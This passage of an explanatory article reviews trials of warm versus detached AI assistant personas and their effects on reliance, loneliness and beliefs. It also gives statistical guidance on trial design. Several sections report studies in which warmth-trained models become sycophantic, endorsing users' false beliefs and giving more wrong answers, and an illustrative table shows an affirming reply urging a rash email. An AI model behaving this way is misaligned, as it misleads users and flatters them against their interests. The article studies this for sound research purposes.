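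The odds of the "dependency" pattern were 1.32 times as high with warm models as with detached ones, but this is weaker evidence of dependency than the name suggests. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point in the final week counts as showing signs of dependency. The warm models' novelty could also wear off, while people gradually came to like the detached ones. That difference in liking alone would move people from the first row of the table to the second, even if warmth had no effect on how their sadness changed.

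Unchanged wellbeing doesn't show whether participants became dependent on the model. Kirk and colleagues worry that attachment grew without any benefit to health, and that perceived understanding fell in all arms, faster with warmer models. But people can be fond of a radio programme for years without any change in their scores on a depression questionnaire. Mild attachment, heightened by the coming farewell, is enough to explain what the trial measured, though dependence remains possible. A longer trial could look for dependence directly. Researchers could extend some participants' access without announcing it beforehand, and see whether their separation distress still rises in week four. They could also offer unpaid extra conversations, record who takes them, and ask everyone a month later whether they miss the model or have found a replacement.

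### What people talked about also mattered

The computer assigned subjects and personas independently, so the trial can separate their effects. Differences in this table are in points out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

| Outcome | Warm minus detached | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | -4.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
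| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal things | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for future AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | -0.06 SD |

The model's manner mostly changed how people felt about it, while the topic of conversation had more influence on whether they relied on it and confided in it. The difference in reliance between topics also grew, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, which counts acting on the AI's advice. A conversation about a difficult manager produces advice to act on, but a debate about the NHS rarely does.

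Emotional conversations left people's emotional health 0.06 SD lower than political ones did, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Going over one's problems every day may harm people slightly, as Fréget and colleagues suspected it might in their French trial. Arguing about policy may also help a little, since it is stimulating and takes people's minds off themselves. The order of the final session may have contributed too, because people in the emotional arms answered the wellbeing questionnaires just after several minutes of thinking about something that troubled them.

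Kirk and colleagues favour the second explanation because people who had debated politics for a month ended with better emotional health than people who had had a single session, while people who had discussed their feelings for a month ended about the same. They therefore think that emotional conversations did no direct harm, but that people who had them missed a benefit they could have gained from other conversations. This argument relies on a comparison between two studies to which participants were not randomly assigned. The paper also reports the gain from political conversations as 0.09 SD with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, although the estimate should lie near the middle of its interval. The earlier draft gives 0.16 SD with the same interval, which fits, so the researchers probably revised the estimate and forgot to update the interval. It is worth checking for a corrected version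 before citing the gain.

These effects are separate, which matters for a company choosing a persona. Users will still tell a detached assistant about their divorces and bad managers, and those conversations may increase reliance whatever the assistant's tone. Memory, the third factor the researchers varied, had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable people found the model, or on their emotional or social health.

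### Beliefs about AI

After four weeks, people in the warm arms rated AI assistants in general 11.0 points higher for how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on questions about whether they really are conscious and have feelings. Most participants remained sceptical. A single session had no detectable effect on these beliefs a month later. People in the warm arms also placed their own assistant 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale, one of the largest effects in the trial, though the average rating was still on the tool side. These are changes in belief, not welfare, but they could affect welfare later, because someone who thinks an assistant can be hurt may find it harder to stop using it.

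### How far the results reach

The 20 main conversations added up to between 100 and 200 minutes over the month, too little time to displace many evenings with friends. Because the researchers set the schedule, the trial would also have missed any harm from a warm model drawing people into longer use. Participants talked when a session was due and chose a subject from a menu, so the trial would have missed the benefit to someone who turns to a kind assistant when they most need one.

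Because the sample was matched to the census, its averages are useful for judging a general-purpose assistant, but we can learn little from them about very lonely people. Participants presumably kept using their own assistants outside the study, which would have made the arms more alike. Llama-3.1-70B was already far smaller than the leading models when the trial ran.

Higher steering doses made the model not only warmer but also markedly more sycophantic on standard tests. People in the warm arms may therefore have received more agreement as well as more affection, and either could have made them sadder to leave.

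## Separating warmth from agreement

Suppose the person whose manager criticized their report comes back the next day and says, "He's jealous of me. I'm going to email the whole team about it." A kind friend might tell them it's a bad idea, or might go along with it to avoid upsetting them. If a warm assistant goes along with such plans more often than a detached one, a trial comparing the two will measure the combined effect of sympathy and agreement. Researchers could then mistake the effects of agreement, good or bad, for effects of warmth.

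In tests by Kirk and colleagues, the steered Llama's average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of -1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The UK trial used a narrower range of multipliers. If sycophancy rose evenly with the multiplier, the trial's warm arms were on average about 26 percentage points more sycophantic than its detached arms. The arms differed much less on most other measures, such as knowledge and mathematics, where scores at the trial's multipliers stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's.

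The political conversations allow a rough check. The model always argued for the proposal in them, so it couldn't adopt the user's opinion, though it could still praise their reasoning. If agreement caused much of the sadness at parting, the warm models should have caused less sadness in political conversations than in personal ones.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when developers train for warmth alone. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on these rewrites: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

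The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models answer that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

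The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
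| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports increases in error rate of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for plain questions was 7.4. When users stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points. The warm models were already about 7 points worse when there was no belief to agree with, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest two reasons why warmth might increase agreement. People often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and models learn from what people write. The people who rate replies during training may also reward kind answers over correct ones. A third reason is that the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth in their experiment.

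They also tested other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on one of them. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in a system prompt caused smaller and less consistent losses.

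The most useful control was a set of models trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not necessarily make models much less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the warm models' loss of accuracy came specifically from warmth. The 2026 version qualifies this with "probably", because the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways.

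Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree with that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on conversations from the same source, but added a control that kept the original replies. On the misconceptions test, accuracy fell by 9, 9 and 3 points after training on the original replies, and by 9, 6 and 2 points after training on warm ones. On trivia, accuracy fell 4 points more with warm replies than with the original ones for two of the models, but 9 points less for the third. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

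The two results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only models of around 8 billion parameters, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. They also trained their control models to imitate unedited replies from an older ChatGPT, whereas the cold control used rewritten replies.

Their experiment is a weak test of whether warmth increases agreement, because the models had almost no room to become more sycophantic. Before training, they resisted the user's view in only 3.7% to 6.4% of test cases. Shi and colleagues also found that emotional remarks made models slightly less sycophantic, which fits poorly with the large effect of sadness in the earlier experiments. How much agreement comes with warmth seems to depend on the model and the training data, so researchers need to measure it in the personas they use. There appears to be no comparable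 experiment on the leading models of late 2026.

### Varying agreement and keeping the tone

In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much GPT-4o agreed with users while giving every version the same instructions on tone. A sycophantic version supported the user's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a third challenged the user. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations, choosing from 16 topics that involved a questionable plan or habit, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

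Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version (a gap of 0.20 SD). This is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. Neither time spent with other people nor emotional wellbeing differed detectably.

Satisfaction was preregistered as an exploratory measure, not as one of the four main outcomes. Three of the main outcomes, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average, did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral versions. The fourth was people's preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice, which was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic version. The satisfaction result is therefore a good reason to run another trial, but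 too tentative to settle how agreement affects relationships.

The researchers suspect that being understood easily by an AI makes other people seem less understanding by comparison. Participants who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, while those who used the sycophantic version felt only 0.13 points more understood by people. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. A separate experiment with 592 people gives the idea some support. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, participants expected that it would take slightly more effort (0.18 SD) to make someone close to them understand.

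But the researchers randomized which AI people used, not the gap. Someone who had a bad week with their family may report both less satisfaction and less understanding, whatever the AI did. The sycophantic version's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others, and its users were more inclined to act on it. Some of these users may have had worse conversations because they followed that advice.

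The tone may also have differed slightly between the versions. To make the neutral version, the researchers had a model remove any remaining validating or affirming language from each reply. That could have made the replies cooler as well as less agreeable, so tone might explain part of the difference. Independent raters could check this by scoring the warmth of replies from both versions.

The group without AI adds limited evidence. It completed only the first and last surveys, and the main satisfaction result compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one, not with this group.

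People nonetheless tend to choose agreement. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The appeal might fade over a month, as it did for the warm models in the UK trial, but a developer who designs a warm persona around such first impressions is still likely to end up with a sycophantic one.

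### Varying the tone and keeping the facts

Warmth might also affect how people treat an answer even when its content stays the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Half the answers were wrong. The warm answers contained the same facts as the neutral ones but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

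Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 for none. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that someone agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. A person who would otherwise accept a wrong answer 30% of the time would accept it about 47% of the time.

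Yazan and colleagues emphasize this effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on correct answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right, perhaps because many who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

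In a persona trial, equally good advice may therefore have different consequences depending on the persona. If a warm assistant also makes more mistakes, its users may be more likely to act on them. Researchers could test this at the end of a trial with a short quiz in which some of the assistant's answers are wrong, and correct those answers right afterwards.

### A trial that crosses the two

To separate tone from agreement, researchers can assign each independently, which gives four versions of the assistant. In reply to the plan to email the whole team, they might answer like this:

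| | Candid | Affirming |
|---|---|---|
| **Detached** | "I advise against sending it. One harsh meeting doesn't show that he is jealous." | "Your reading is correct. Sending the email is justified." |
| **Warm** | "I'm so sorry, that meeting sounds awful. Please don't send it, though. One harsh meeting doesn't show that he's jealous." | "I'm so sorry, that meeting sounds awful. You're right about him, and they should all know. Send it!" |

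A candid assistant agrees when the user is right, so the two columns should differ only when the user's belief or plan is doubtful. Every version of the assistant should refuse to endorse anything dangerous.

Researchers can then calculate two effects of warmth:

$$\text{main effect} = \frac{(\text{WC} - \text{DC}) + (\text{WA} - \text{DA})}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (\text{WA} - \text{DA}) - (\text{WC} - \text{DC})$$

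W and D stand for the average outcome with a warm or detached tone, and C and A for candid or affirming content. The main effect of warmth is the difference between warm and detached tones, averaged over both kinds of content. The interaction is how much that difference changes when the assistant is affirming instead of candid.

Here are two invented sets of results for satisfaction with human company, on a seven-point scale:

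| Version | Effects add up | Effects interact |
|---|---|---|
| Detached and candid | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Detached and affirming | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Warm and candid | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Warm and affirming | 5.5 | 5.2 |

In the first set, warmth raises satisfaction by 0.1 points with either kind of content, and affirmation lowers it by 0.2 with either tone, so the interaction is zero. In a trial with only two arms, one detached and candid and the other warm and affirming, satisfaction would be 0.1 points lower with the warm assistant. Researchers would wrongly conclude that warmth slightly reduces satisfaction.

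In the second set, warmth raises welfare by 0.2 points when the assistant is candid and lowers it by 0.4 when the assistant affirms. The interaction is -0.6, and the main effect is -0.1, which describes neither situation well. The best version is warm and candid. The two-arm trial would find a loss of 0.4 points, so a company might drop the warm persona when it only needed to stop the flattery. The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, so detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

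*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied warmth and agreement separately in a small experiment. In it, 224 people discussed self-driving cars for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. The complimentary chatbot seemed more authentic when it kept presenting both sides (4.03 on a seven-point scale) than when it adopted the user's opinion (3.55). The neutral chatbot showed the opposite pattern (3.71 for presenting both sides and 4.09 for adopting the user's opinion). The effect of agreement on perceived authenticity was therefore 0.86 points lower when the chatbot was complimentary, so people seem to distrust agreement more when it comes with praise.

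Sun and Wang measured trust, not welfare, and did not fully separate warmth from agreement. They instructed the complimentary chatbot to say "You're absolutely right!", so it partly affirmed users even in the version that presented both sides. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81 for how complimentary it was. A welfare trial would need a clearer contrast in tone and a warm persona that can disagree.

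### Can a warm assistant be candid?

Research on the internal workings of models gives some reason to think that warmth and agreement can be separated. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise have distinct representations in a model, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken each one separately. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, pass on the user's stated opinion. Disabling these heads made the model much less sycophantic and left its factual accuracy largely intact. Neither study shows that a less sycophantic model would stay warm, but both suggest that developers can reduce agreement without removing everything pleasant about an assistant.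 The separation also means that a model that no longer agrees too readily may still flatter users.

Practical attempts have had less success. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts, including one that told the model to put accuracy first and another that warned against sycophancy. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers in 89% of test cases and a small Llama in 77%. They also trained models to be warm in emotional conversations and firm when a user was wrong, but this raised the Llama's resistance only from 3.7% to 9.6% of cases. In a preliminary experiment on one model, rewarding empathy directly made it more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

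The models were mostly small, and a leading company may do better with its own. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they leave open whether this would work.

If no single model can be warm and still disagree when it should, a trial could use two. The first would write the advice with no information about which tone the user will get, and the second would rewrite it as warm or detached. Yazan and colleagues prepared their opening answers in a similar way. This would delay replies in a live conversation, and the second model might soften "please don't send it" into "maybe sleep on it". Before the trial, researchers should therefore test both versions on the same false beliefs and bad plans, over whole conversations and with users who push back, and count how often each one disagrees.

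Few companies would choose a flattering persona on purpose, so a company that can run only two trial arms should compare a warm, candid assistant with a detached, candid one. The comparison would show whether warmth is worth having in a candid assistant, though not whether flattery changes the effect of warmth.

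## Analysing a trial when the persona changes how much people use it

People may talk for longer to an assistant whose manner they like, and both the manner and the extra time can affect them. The UK trial largely avoided this problem by fixing the number and rough length of its conversations. But ordinary users choose how long to talk, so a trial that resembles ordinary use has to let participants do the same. Its researchers then have to decide how to treat conversation time in their analysis.

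The 28-day ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows how much can depend on that decision. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could chat for as long as they liked. The 981 people in the analysis averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Over four weeks, people with the engaging voice therefore spent an average of about 50 minutes longer with ChatGPT than people with text did.

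Only the two voices allow a fair comparison of personas, because text also differs from them in medium. Use of the two voices differed by 0.6 minutes a day, or 11%.

### Two reports of one trial

Fang and colleagues adjusted for minutes of use in the first version of their paper (March 2025) and reported that both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text. These advantages faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper, also associates voice with better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration".

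The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) differs considerably from the earlier one. It reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever version of it they had.

The revised analysis, from October 2025, predicts each outcome in week four from the assigned mode and topic, adjusting for age, gender and the first measurement of that outcome. The listed adjustments no longer include minutes of use. Neither mode nor topic had a significant effect on loneliness or socializing, though people assigned to text tended to score slightly worse. Dropping the adjustment for minutes probably explains much of the change between the two versions, because adjusting for use can create an apparent benefit where there is none.

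### How adjusting for use can mislead

Minutes of use are a post-treatment variable, which means they are measured after assignment and the persona may have changed them. Suppose each arm of a trial holds 50 lonely people, who score 3 on a loneliness scale, and 50 others, who score 1. The persona doesn't change anyone's loneliness, but it does change how long some people talk. With the neutral persona, the lonely people talk for ten minutes a day and the others stop after two, while with the warm persona everyone talks for ten.

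| | Neutral persona | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use by the 50 lonely people | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Daily use by the 50 others | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average loneliness in the whole arm | 2 | 2 |
| Average loneliness among ten-minute users | 3 | 2 |

Comparing the whole arms correctly shows no effect. But a researcher who compares people with equal use will find that the warm persona's ten-minute users are a full point less lonely than the neutral persona's. The warm persona hasn't helped any of them. The gap appears because only its ten-minute users include the people who were never lonely.

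Adjusting for minutes in a regression, the usual method, gives the same wrong answer. With two arms and one adjustment, the result is

$$\text{adjusted difference} = \text{difference in average loneliness} - c \times \text{difference in average minutes}$$

where $c$ is how much lonelier people are for each extra minute of use, compared with others in the same arm. In the example, lonely people in the neutral arm score 2 points higher and talk for 8 minutes longer, so $c$ is 0.25. The warm arm averages 10 minutes and the neutral arm 6. The adjusted difference is therefore 0 − 0.25 × 4, or −1.

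The same arithmetic suggests that adjusting for minutes in the March analysis made both voices look better than they were, because both increased use and heavier users were lonelier. If each extra daily minute was associated with 0.055 SD more loneliness, adjusting for the 1.81-minute gap between text and the engaging voice would make that voice appear to reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD. That is as large as the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks.

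Adjusting for loneliness before the trial as well would solve the problem in this example, because only prior loneliness determines who talks for longer. It wouldn't always work. Suppose all 200 people start with a score of 1, and half of each arm then has a bad month because a partner leaves or a friend moves away. Their scores rise to 3 and they talk to the assistant for ten minutes a day, whichever persona they have. The others behave as before. The final scores and minutes are the same as in the table, so the false benefit is still one point, but there are now no differences at the start to adjust for. Researchers would have to measure everything during the month that affected both loneliness and use.

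Adjusting for usage can also hide harm. Suppose a warm persona keeps people talking to the assistant during the half hour when they used to ring a friend, and they become lonelier as a result. The persona harms them by increasing their use, so researchers who compare only people with equal use remove that harm from the estimate and may conclude that the persona is safe.

The effect of a warm persona per minute of use is still worth knowing, especially if a company is thinking of limiting use, but measuring it takes a different trial rather than an adjustment afterwards. Researchers could randomly assign both a persona (warm or detached) and a time limit (none or, say, ten minutes a day), which gives four groups. If the warm persona were harmful only without the limit, the extra time would be the likely cause. However, a limit can't make people talk for longer than they want to, so use would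 become more similar between the personas but not identical.

### Losing people from the analysis

Excluding people because of how they used the assistant causes a similar problem. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the ChatGPT trial and gives a full account of who is missing from it. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed 981, or 39%.

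| Reason for leaving someone out | People |
|---|---|
| Missed too many daily tasks | 644 |
| Did not complete the first or last survey | 535 |
| Withdrew, or had enrolled twice | 122 |
| Missed weekly surveys | 102 |
| Sent too few messages or had too few sessions | 101 |
| Had a voice version but typed instead | 29 |
| Other incomplete records, or a gender the analysis could not include | 13 |
| No recorded use | 12 |

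Most of these exclusions depend on what people did after assignment. If a dull persona makes people skip their daily tasks, the exclusions remove those people from its results. In the earlier example, with 100 people in each arm, suppose 20 of the 50 lonely people in the neutral arm get bored and quit, while nobody leaves the warm arm. The 80 people left in the neutral arm average 1.75 and the 100 in the warm arm average 2. The warm persona now seems to have made people lonelier, but only because more of the lonely people in its arm stayed in the study.

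The 29 people who typed instead of talking are a small group, but the rule that excluded them could apply only to the voice arms. Someone who typed because they live with others, or dislike speaking aloud to a machine, would have stayed in the analysis if they had been assigned to text. The researchers had preregistered their exclusions, which prevented them from picking rules to suit the results but could not keep the arms alike.

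Researchers should follow everyone in the trial, including those who stop using the assistant. They can pay participants for completing surveys whether or not they use the assistant, and tell them so at the start. They should also report how many participants dropped out of each arm, and why. If many final surveys are missing, they can calculate how much the missing participants' outcomes would have to differ from those of the people who responded to overturn the result.

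### Comparing people as assigned

The sound procedure is to compare everyone assigned to the warm persona with everyone assigned to the detached one, however much they used it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It can be as simple as

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau W_i + \gamma B_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is person $i$'s loneliness at the end of the trial, $B_i$ is their loneliness before assignment, and $W_i$ is 1 for the warm persona and 0 for the detached one. $\tau$ is the effect of assigning the warm persona rather than the detached one, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, and including $B_i$ makes the estimate more precise by accounting for earlier differences in loneliness. Researchers can also include age, gender or earlier use of AI for the same reason, provided that they measure them before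 assignment.

The ChatGPT trial's analysis of dependence and problematic use broke this rule, and even the revised analysis adjusts for scores taken after the first week of chatting. The lack of an effect on those two outcomes is therefore less reassuring than the lack of an effect on loneliness.

Researchers can then treat minutes of use as an outcome, putting them in place of $Y_i$ to estimate how much the persona changes them. The effects on use and on $Y_i$ are more informative together than either is alone. If a warm persona raised use by half and left loneliness unchanged, the extra time might be harmless, or it might have made people 0.05 SD lonelier while the warm manner made them 0.05 SD less lonely. The random time limits described above could distinguish between these explanations.

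An intention-to-treat estimate includes people who hardly opened the assistant, so it will usually be smaller than the effect on regular users. It is the right estimate for a company choosing a default persona, since some of its customers will hardly open the assistant either. Comparing only regular users could be misleading, because the people who become regulars with a warm assistant may differ from those who do with a detached one, as in the table.

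The revised abstract's finding about heavier users needs the same caution. Nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT more, so confounding could explain the worse outcomes. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

Researchers also can't find the effect of a minute of use by dividing the difference in loneliness between two personas by the difference in minutes. That calculation, a simple form of instrumental-variable analysis, assumes that the persona affects loneliness only through time spent, but the main reason to study a persona's manner is that it may affect loneliness in other ways. The method makes more sense with randomly assigned time limits. If a limit cut use by four minutes a day and loneliness by 0.04 SD, each minute would account for about 0.01 SD, as long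 as the limit didn't also annoy people or lead them to change their habits in other ways.

### Counting the tests

The ChatGPT trial had four main outcomes. If researchers compare each voice with text, and personal and non-personal topics with open-ended ones, they make four comparisons per outcome, or 16 in all. Even if neither mode nor topic had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would be

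$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

This treats the tests as independent, which they aren't quite, but it shows that chance would produce about one or two weak results. Fang and colleagues found two of roughly this kind in their revised analysis. People assigned personal topics scored lower than those with open-ended topics on dependence (−0.09, p = 0.05) and problematic use (−0.04, p = 0.04). These differences are about 0.12 and 0.11 SD if they are in points on the questionnaires' own scales. Neither was significant after correction for the number of tests.

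One standard correction, Holm's method, ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. With 16 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/16, or about 0.003, the next below 0.05/15, and so on. The researchers stop at the first result that fails. They can avoid much of this correction by naming one main outcome and one main comparison beforehand, such as loneliness in the warm versus the detached persona group, and treating everything else as exploratory.

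Correction reduces false positives but also makes real effects harder to detect. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes in the ChatGPT trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more. Adjusting for baseline scores would make smaller differences detectable. Even so, the revised finding of no significant effect doesn't rule out effects of the size Zhao and colleagues found, and it shouldn't be cited as proof that the engaging voice was harmless.

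### Whom people would turn to afterwards

Shi and colleagues also used the same trial to measure whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could tick one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or no preference. Over the 28 days, the share who ticked the chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who ticked either kind of human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on the assigned topic.

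| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. That claim is too strong for the shift towards AI, which was nearly as large among people who could talk about anything as it was in the personal group. A language model classified only 9.6% of the conversations in the first group as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. The claim fits the shift away from people better, because only the personal group differed significantly from the non-personal group on that measure.

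Because the researchers assigned the topics, this is much better evidence of cause than the link between loneliness and heavy use. But the three groups already differed before the trial. With about 327 people in each group, differences this wide in the "before" shares for AI would arise by chance in only about three trials in a thousand. This may be one of those trials, or people who disliked confiding in a machine may have dropped out of the personal group, leaving members who were keener on AI and perhaps easier to win over. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preference, but that can't fully make up for the people who left. Comparing starting preferences among everyone who completed the first survey, before exclusions, would help show which explanation is right.

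The same paper reports a result that could easily be mistaken for evidence about warm personas. The researchers measured how often the chatbot validated users' feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy, and found that people were more likely to choose AI afterwards when it did these things more. Each standard deviation increase in validation was associated with 1.98 times the odds of choosing AI, after adjustment for initial preference, topic and mode. The odds ratios for affection and empathy were 1.80 and 1.79, and all three results remained significant after correction for 13 tests.

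A chatbot mostly validates feelings when someone tells it about them. People who talked more about their troubles would have received more sympathy and may already have been turning to AI, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove that confounding. The chatbot's behaviour, like minutes of use, is a post-treatment variable. A fair test of warmth would compare the preferences of people assigned the engaging voice with those of people assigned the neutral one. The main article treats the mode as irrelevant to its question and leaves its effect on preferences to a supplement.

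### Asking people what they want before assigning it

Researchers can safely use some differences between people in the analysis because they record them before assignment. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then assigned partners mostly at random, regardless of people's answers, and told people which kind of partner they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both the AI and the human listeners were told to be supportive. Their analysis covers 944 people who each described their experience in a five-minute text conversation.

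Among people who wanted an AI, those who got one were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human, and they felt more empathy from their partner. Among people who wanted a human, those who got an AI were about half a point more satisfied, but they did not report significantly more empathy or enjoyment. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI, so people's expectations probably changed how they experienced similar replies.

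People tended to prefer the kind of partner they had just talked to, whatever they had wanted at first. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would pick an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Assignment was not perfectly random, because people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 25 points. Participants stated this preference right after a single conversation, and the human alternative was a stranger rather than a friend.

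A persona trial could borrow this design. Researchers would ask participants whether they prefer the warm or the detached version, then assign one at random and estimate the effect separately for those who preferred each version. If warmth helped only those who preferred it, a company should offer it as a setting instead of making it the default. The UK trial asked participants about their ideal assistant before it began, so researchers could already get a first answer from its data.

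## Reading long-term observational data

Randomized comparisons of personas have lasted six weeks at most, so researchers who want to study the effects of a year's use have to observe people who were already using an assistant. Those people also use assistants more than trial participants do. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes a day, while the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues followed for a year gave an average answer at the start that was just below the category "31 to 60 minutes a day". The Character.AI users had also chosen the product themselves, and often the character they talked to. Trials mostly miss such people, who may be the most affected by a persona.

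The difficulty is that whatever led someone to pick a warm product may also explain how they feel a year later.

### How a harmless persona can look harmful

Suppose 1,000 people choose between a warm product and a detached one, and neither product changes anyone's loneliness. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, 400 lonely people score 3 and the other 600 score 1.5. Most of the lonely people choose the warm product, and most of the others choose the detached one.

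| | Warm product | Detached product |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people (score 3) | 300 | 100 |
| Other people (score 1.5) | 200 | 400 |
| Average loneliness | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Users of the warm product are 0.6 points lonelier, but the persona caused none of this difference. Based on the spread of scores in the ChatGPT trial, the difference is almost 0.8 SD, about eight times the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

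A researcher who knew exactly how lonely everyone was beforehand could compare equally lonely people and find no difference. Real questionnaires measure loneliness less accurately. If a questionnaire put one person in five into the wrong group, the gap after adjustment would still be about 0.42 points, so adjusting would remove less than a third of the false harm. When a paper reports that it controlled for earlier loneliness, it therefore matters how accurately the researchers measured that loneliness.

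Factors other than loneliness could also confound the comparison. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use all helped explain loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. This suggests that personality and circumstances account for much of the link between use and loneliness. But problematic use can result from heavy use, so adjusting for it could hide harm.

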